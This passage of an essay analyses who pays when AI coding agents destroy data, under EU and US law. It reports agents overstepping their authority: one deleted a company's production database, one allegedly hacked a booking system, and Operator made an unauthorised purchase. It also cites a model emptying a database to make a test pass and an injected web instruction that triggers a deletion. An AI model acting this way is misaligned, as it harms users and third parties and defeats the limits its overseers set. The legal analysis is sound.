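The hobbyist can claim compensation regardless of the vendor's terms. If a specialist charges €900 to recover the photographs, the vendor owes €900. If the photographs can't be recovered, the award may be small, because family pictures have little market value and many legal systems don't compensate for sentimental value. The firm can't claim anything under the Directive, even if it lost €200,000, because it isn't a natural person and it used the data for professional purposes.

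| Person or company affected | Claim under the 2024 Directive |
|---|---|
| Hobbyist who lost family photographs | Yes, mainly for the cost of recovery |
| Freelancer who lost clients' files | No, because the data was professional |
| Person who kept holiday pictures and work files in one folder | Probably for the pictures only |
| Firm that lost its database | No |
| Families whose photographs a storage company's agent deleted | Yes, if the agent or the storage app was defective |
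| Visitor injured by a lift running defective agent-written code | Yes, including lost earnings |

Most people who have publicly reported losses from coding agents were at work or working on software. William Baude's syllabus and lecture notes were professional data, so he would have had no claim even if he had had no backup. The Directive may matter more to people who never use a coding agent. If a photo storage company's agent wipes its servers, the company can't claim for its own losses, but thousands of its private customers can, and they can sue the agent's maker as well as the company. The people who arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's customers and found no bookings would have no such claim, because they suffered inconvenience and perhaps lost money, but lost no data of their own.

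### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Companies as well as individuals could have used it. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Claimants would still have had to establish the fault itself.

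The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela put the emphasis elsewhere in October 2026, telling the European Parliament that the Commission had supported the proposal but that national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He also pointed out that the AI Act and the 2024 Directive already cover some aspects of liability.

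Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want the proposal back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, argues that the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating anyone. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, disagrees and says the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

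Benifei is right about the gap, and Síkela's answer doesn't fill it for a firm that has lost a database. But the old proposal would have helped that firm less than its supporters suggest. Coding agents generally aren't on the AI Act's list of high-risk systems, so the disclosure rules wouldn't normally have applied, and the firm would still have had to show what the vendor did wrong.

National law therefore governs claims for professional data, business downtime and other losses outside the Directive, and the results will vary. French fault law covers any kind of damage, but a customer generally has to sue its own supplier in contract. German fault law protects listed interests such as health and property, so a firm would have to argue that deleting its data damaged its property. Faegre Drinker notes that in June it was unsettled whether claimants could still use Germany's separate fault-based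 rules alongside the new law. In both countries, the firm would have to study the vendor's terms first, because article 15 doesn't protect it.

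## Whether strict liability suits software

Apart from Europeans who lose private files, most users who lose data to a coding agent have to base any claim on the vendor's fault or its contract. Lawyers and economists have long disagreed about whether software companies should bear more of these losses.

"Strict liability" has a narrow and a broad meaning in this debate. In the narrow sense, which product defect law uses, the user must still prove a defect. In the broad sense, or full strict liability, the vendor would pay for any harm its agent caused, even without a defect. Herbosch recommends something close to this for the developers of AI agents.

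### From insecure software to coding agents

*Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) traces calls for reform to a 1979 article. Since then, American courts have let people sue when software caused a physical injury, as when a faulty heart monitor burned a patient's heart. Musser finds that developers face essentially no liability for purely financial losses, because of the economic loss rule and the disclaimers in their licences.

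In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to plan the country's defence against cyberattacks, proposed liability for companies that leave known security flaws unrepaired. In March 2023 the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy called for a broader law aimed at companies that "fail to take reasonable precautions to secure their software" (quoted in Woods 2023). This is a negligence standard, not strict liability. Congress does not appear to have passed such a law, and Musser noted in 2025 that the Trump administration had shown no particular interest in one.

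Almost all of these proposals cover only vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit. Musser considers this a mistake and compares two disasters that each cost about $10 billion. In 2017, Russian-backed hackers hid the NotPetya malware in accounting software made by Linkos, a Ukrainian company that almost certainly could not have stopped them. In 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers the faulty update that grounded Delta's flights. Most proposals would let victims sue Linkos but not CrowdStrike, which had taken far greater risks.

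This distinction seems even stranger when applied to coding agents. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, the agent reads the page, and the model outputs a command that deletes the user's database. The user could claim because the agent has a vulnerability. If the model outputs the same command without an attacker, the user could not claim, even though the loss is the same. Scaffold bugs, model misjudgments and undisclosed background processes can destroy data without an attacker, so a law limited to vulnerabilities would not cover most of the losses that users of coding agents have reported.

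Unlike most older software, an agent can do damage while running normally, using permissions that its user granted. The vendor and the user therefore both have more influence over the outcome than they would with a word processor.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

Supporters of strict liability argue that the maker can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost. For example, a vendor can write a confirmation step once for a million users. The Federalist Society's *Liability in the Digital Ecosystem* (2023) quotes the national strategy's version of this argument, which places responsibility on those "best positioned to reduce risk".

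Herbosch also argues that strict liability gives a company more reason to limit how widely people use its product and to look for precautions that no court would think to demand. The company pays for every loss under strict liability, whereas under negligence it pays nothing for the harm that remains after it has taken reasonable care.

Opponents reply that nobody can eliminate bugs. In the podcast *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024), Stanford policy adviser Jim Dempsey says that perfectly secure software either doesn't exist or would be too expensive and unusable. He adds that no other industry has to sell perfectly safe products. Herbosch likewise accepts that each gain in an AI system's accuracy costs more than the last.

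That is true, but strict liability doesn't require perfection. A vendor that finds prevention too expensive can pay for the harm instead. In the invented example from the risk-utility test, a vendor with both a confirmation prompt and delayed deletion leaves its users with $10,000 of expected losses a year, over a million sessions. Under strict liability, it could cover those losses by adding one cent to its price per session, before legal costs. A vendor with neither safeguard would have to add 50 cents.

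A better objection is that users, who control credentials and backups, would have less reason to be careful if the vendor paid for all the damage. Herbosch would address this by reducing the award when the user was careless and expecting more care from users who understood the risk.

Herbosch thinks strict liability is probably the best rule for highly complex systems, even when the victim chose to use them, because a vendor that can't predict what its model will do can't fully inform its customers of the risks. If users knew exactly how risky each agent was, they could avoid the dangerous ones, and competition would give vendors much of the incentive they need to make agents safer.

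Herbosch would relax the rule for products whose benefits go mostly to society at large, because a developer that pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit may not build them. The case for that exception seems weak for coding agents. A safer self-driving car protects everyone on the road, whereas most of the benefit of a finished programming job goes to the customer who paid for it.

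### Who can spread the loss

A vendor can also spread losses across its customers by charging each subscriber slightly more, so that a customer who loses a database doesn't bear the whole cost. In effect, strict liability bundles insurance with the product. This isn't entirely fair if everyone pays the same price, because customers with little to lose, such as students, help insure those with much more to lose, such as banks.

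Insurance works best when losses are independent, and software losses often aren't. Musser (2025) points out in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* that every customer has the same code, so one bad update can hurt all of them within hours. Their losses then spread to other businesses. A few companies also dominate many software markets, so bankrupting one could leave its customers worse protected.

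This objection is strong for a scaffold bug in an automatic update but much weaker for model misjudgments. Suppose a vendor expects 1,000 wrong deletions a year and they occur independently. In 19 years out of 20, the actual number would be between about 940 and 1,060, and an insurer can easily plan for that. Misjudgments fit the defect categories badly, but they may be the easiest failures to insure. (A new version of the model could still raise the rate for everyone at once.)

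Legislators could cap the damages. The Solarium Commission proposed a limit of 15% of the developer's annual revenue, but Musser notes that its text left unclear whether the limit applied to each plaintiff or to all of them together. If 425 large customers could each claim 15%, the developer would owe up to 6,375% of its revenue. If they all shared a single 15%, the first to win judgments might take everything, so plaintiffs would rush to court. Musser suggests letting the developer move all the claims into one class action, in which a court would divide a limited fund. Musser also suggests letting only the developer's own customers sue.

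That second suggestion conflicts with Herbosch's view that people who never chose the AI have the strongest claims. The conflict is limited, because Musser mainly worries about financial losses, while Herbosch's examples are a misdiagnosed patient and an injured cyclist. But it matters for businesses such as the car rental companies whose bookings disappeared with PocketOS's database. They had no contract with Cursor, so Musser's limit would bar them from suing it.

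### Who has the evidence

Under full strict liability, the user does not have to prove that the vendor was careless, a question that depends heavily on the vendor's own code, tests and records. But the user must still prove that the agent caused the loss, and some of the evidence for that is on the user's own computer. One developer blamed Claude Code for resetting a project every ten minutes, but the cause was a tool the developer had built. The difficulty of getting evidence is therefore at least as good a reason for a duty to keep logs and hand them over as it is for liability without fault.

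Herbosch suggests that claimants could also be helped by probabilistic causality, which courts have used mainly in medical cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a badly trained model deletes the wrong folder in 3 of every 1,000 runs and a properly trained one would do so in 2. The bad training accounts for only a third of the deletions, so no user can show that it more likely than not caused a particular loss. Under the ordinary rule, no user recovers anything. Under probabilistic causality, a user who lost $60,000 would receive a third of that, $20,000. This seems fairer than awarding full damages or nothing, but it requires reliable error rates, which few users could get without the vendor's help.

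### Small companies and free software

A large lab can absorb a few expensive judgments, while a three-person company that sells a scaffold might have to close after one. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that laws written for a new technology tend to protect established companies, which have the most influence over the drafting. This is an argument against a special liability statute for AI but not against tort claims, since Dickinson thinks tort, contract and other general rules can already govern AI.

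Strict liability would be especially hard on volunteers who give a scaffold away, because they can't raise its price to cover the cost of claims. It might also lead them to withdraw useful tools. Lawmakers can avoid this by covering only commercial suppliers, as American product law and the 2024 Directive broadly do. A company that builds a paid product on a free component then has a reason to inspect the component or pay somebody to maintain it, which is help that many free projects badly need.

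### A standard of care for developers

Defenders of negligence liability think it can improve software without making vendors pay for unavoidable losses. Calo told Axios that negligence law can still push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. But a court applying negligence law has to decide what reasonable care means for a programmer. Choi (2019) complains in *Software As a Profession* that courts and scholars have avoided this question by turning to immunity, strict liability or insurance.

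In an ordinary negligence case, the jury can decide that a whole industry is careless. An article in Communications of the ACM gives the example of a home inspector who follows the industry's standard checklist and still loses because the jury finds the checklist inadequate. In malpractice cases against doctors and lawyers, the custom of the profession sets the standard instead.

Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) considers whether the professional test should apply to people who build AI models. According to Sharma (2025), Choi is sceptical that it suits AI engineers. A reviewer on Jotwell agrees with his conclusion that strict liability is preferable in the near term. Sharma doubts that changing the standard of care would do much by itself, and wants AI engineers to become a true profession with institutions that govern its members.

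Custom is a risky standard for coding agents because the industry is young and its vendors face the same commercial pressures. If most vendors shipped agents with the sandbox off, that would be the custom, though ordinary negligence law allows a court to reject it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs responsible for not carrying working radios, even though few tugs had them.

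Musser nevertheless sees an important advantage in treating developers as professionals. Malpractice is one of the few areas in which tort law compensates purely financial losses between parties to a contract. A firm whose coding agent caused two days of downtime could then sue the developer for lost sales. But American courts have generally refused to recognise computer malpractice, because they don't regard programming as a profession in the legal sense.

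### The defect model and a safe harbour

The Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023) summarises an article in which Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky argue that product liability is a better basis than negligence for suits over insecure software. They say it gives companies better incentives, deals with complex legal issues and narrows the gap in knowledge between the industry and the courts.

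Dempsey explains that their model concentrates on design defects, so a company would pay only if it had rejected a reasonable safer design, which is much narrower than full strict liability. The model is attractive for a user because an expert can test the product, whereas a negligence case depends more on what the vendor's staff knew and did. It is also easier to extend to coding agents than the vulnerability proposals, because a missing confirmation step can be a design defect even when no attacker is involved.

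Dempsey accepts the defect test but doubts that courts can develop it fast enough. Courts worked out car safety case by case over decades before federal standards existed. Juries also give no reasons, so other companies can learn little from a verdict about what to change.

In *Standards for Software Liability*, Dempsey's alternative is a federal statute with a floor, a defect test and a safe harbour. The floor would make a company liable almost automatically for any mistake on a list of well-known ones, such as shipping a product with a default password. Dempsey would draw the list partly from a catalogue of common software weaknesses kept by the MITRE Corporation, a government contractor. Courts would apply the defect test to other flaws. The safe harbour would protect a company that had followed sound development practices from liability for flaws that were hard to detect.

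He puts the product first because existing security frameworks mostly describe a process in which the developer assesses the risks and then addresses them. A developer that understates the risks can therefore justify doing less.

A floor for coding agents might prohibit cleanup routines that delete anything outside their assigned folder, and any deletion the vendor hasn't disclosed. A longer list would be difficult to write because the public record of agents destroying data is only a few years old, whereas security engineers have studied attacks for decades. The safe harbour is also less convincing when the harm comes from a model's misjudgment. A vendor could follow every approved practice and still sell a model that deletes the wrong folder far more often than its rivals' models. Legislators should therefore make the protection depend on a measured error rate as well as good practice.

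### Borrowing from agency law

Agency law governs people who act for others, such as employees and brokers. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses this law and economic theory to identify what can go wrong when software acts for a user. One of his examples is an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The instruction leaves out which methods the user would accept, when the agent should ask for consent, and whether it may pass work to other agents. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will be enough for software that works very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

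Agency law describes the PocketOS deletion well, because the agent had authority to work in the testing environment and exceeded it. It is much less useful for finding someone to pay for the damage. A human agent who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the principal, but a coding agent owns nothing and isn't a legal person.

Agency law could even work against users. Axios reports that an Australian asked an AI agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class. If a court treated the agent like the user's employee, that person might have a claim against the user, and the company that built the agent could try to stay out of the case.

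In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) advise against applying agency law directly to software. They treat the law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, partly through the interfaces that connect agents to outside services. A host can design its interface to refuse or delay a dangerous request, whatever the model outputs. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is one such safeguard, and would probably have helped PocketOS more than any theory of the agent's duties.

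### Contract and insurance

Some lawyers would leave most of these losses to contract, since a user can value and insure a database more easily than the vendor can. Vendors could also offer a more expensive plan that includes compensation. But this only works if customers have real choices, and Dempsey says almost all the big developers disclaim responsibility in their licences. The national strategy called the result a market failure.

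Insurers have been cautious about AI. The standard American general liability policy covers damage to tangible property, but since the early 2000s its definition of that term has excluded electronic data, so a company usually needs separate cyber or professional cover for a deleted database. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI losses from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk added optional exclusions for generative AI to the standard forms it drafts for much of the American industry.

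Other insurers saw a business opportunity. In spring 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Insurers at Lloyd's of London back the cover.

These exclusions may reflect a shortage of claims data more than a high rate of losses, but they still weaken the argument that vendors can spread the cost. If exclusions became common, a small vendor under strict liability might need larger reserves than it can afford.

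Lawsuits and insurance are of little use for small losses. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, recounts how OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, a loss too small for any lawyer to take the case. Haykel discusses no-fault schemes, which pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since 1988, funded by a tax on each dose. A levy on agent subscriptions could fund a similar scheme, but a flat levy would cost a careful vendor as much as a careless one.

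### Three failures under the rival rules

The table shows whether the vendor would have to compensate a reasonably careful user under each rule in three examples: the cleanup routine that deletes the wrong folder, the model that empties a customer database to make a test pass, and the undisclosed nightly deletion of old project copies. Only the last row accounts for the vendor's terms and the economic loss rule.

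| Rule | Cleanup bug | Emptied database | Nightly deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full strict liability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Product defect law | Probably | Only if a safer design was worth its cost | Probably |
| Ordinary negligence | If reasonable testing would have caught it | If the vendor left out a reasonable safeguard | Almost certainly |
| Professional standard | If competent developers normally test for it | Unclear while customs are still forming | Probably |
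| Dempsey's proposal, extended to data loss | Yes if the floor lists it; otherwise the safe harbour may apply | Probably not if the vendor followed approved practices | Probably, since the vendor knew about the deletions |
| Agency law | Little help | Shows that the agent exceeded its authority, but not who should pay | Suggests a duty to tell the user, but not who should pay |
| Contract and insurance | Only what the terms or a policy provide | Only what the terms or a policy provide | Only what the terms or a policy provide |

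Strict liability adds little in the case of the nightly deletions, because a vendor that hides a destructive process is negligent by almost any standard. It matters more for the cleanup bug, where a careful vendor could avoid liability under negligence law. There is a good case for making that vendor pay anyway, because only the vendor wrote and tested the routine, and the user had no reason to expect the danger.

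The emptied database is the hardest of the three cases. The vendor trained or chose the model and set the default permissions, but the user may have given the agent a powerful credential. Full strict liability, with damages reduced for the user's carelessness, would handle this reasonably well if the vendor could insure against the risk. If it couldn't, a demanding test for design defects might be the better compromise.

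### Refining tort law or replacing it

Herbosch argues that AI agents call for "refinement, rather than wholesale replacement" of existing law. He says courts already deal with uncertain causes in medicine and with complex products elsewhere, in reply to the many scholars who argue that AI is too unpredictable and opaque for traditional tort law. He also rejects proposals to make AI systems legal persons, because somebody would have to give them assets and a human would have to represent them.

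His refinements would still change a good deal. Besides treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, he suggests applying the test for a reasonable alternative design more rigorously. Where a person could have done the job, he says the court should also consider the alternative of not using AI. This would be a severe test if a court applied it to each task a coding agent performs, because a programmer could have done almost any of them. It makes more sense for specific powers, such as the ability to delete a production database without a human's approval.

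Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, also sees great promise in product liability but would combine it with review of AI products before they reach the market. Review could prevent some losses that nobody would sue over, but it would be hard to apply to agents that change several times a week unless reviewers looked only at major changes, such as a new model or wider permissions.

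### Evidence on deterrence and innovation

No study appears to have measured whether strict liability makes software safer. Lam (2015) uses a formal model rather than data to examine whether security standards or liability rules would lead software firms and their customers to invest more sensibly.

Evidence from other industries is mixed. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found in 1993 that American manufacturers with higher liability costs generally did more product research, except where the costs were very high. Critics of strict liability often cite light aircraft. American makers shipped about 17,800 in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994, when Congress barred most suits over planes more than 18 years old. Lawsuits were probably one cause of the collapse, but fuel prices, recessions and a large stock of used planes also hurt sales.

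A study of medical implants by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo may be more relevant. After implant lawsuits reached the companies that supplied the plastics, some of them stopped selling to implant makers. Innovation in implants then fell sharply, while the suppliers' own innovation did not change significantly. Model makers could react the same way if courts held them responsible for other companies' scaffolds, and small tool makers would suffer most. The component rule in the Restatement (Third) reduces that danger.

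The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 2010 that product liability often does little to make widely sold products safer, because regulation and the fear of losing customers already make companies careful, and that lawsuits are expensive. But the fear of losing customers makes companies careful only if customers can find out which products are dangerous. Buyers of coding agents can now compare published cheating rates, but no vendor appears to publish how often its agent deletes the wrong files.

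The 2024 Directive will soon apply in Europe, and researchers could then check whether vendors adopt safer defaults there than in the United States. But most vendors sell much the same agent everywhere, and the Directive excludes damage to data used for work, so even a careful study may find little difference.
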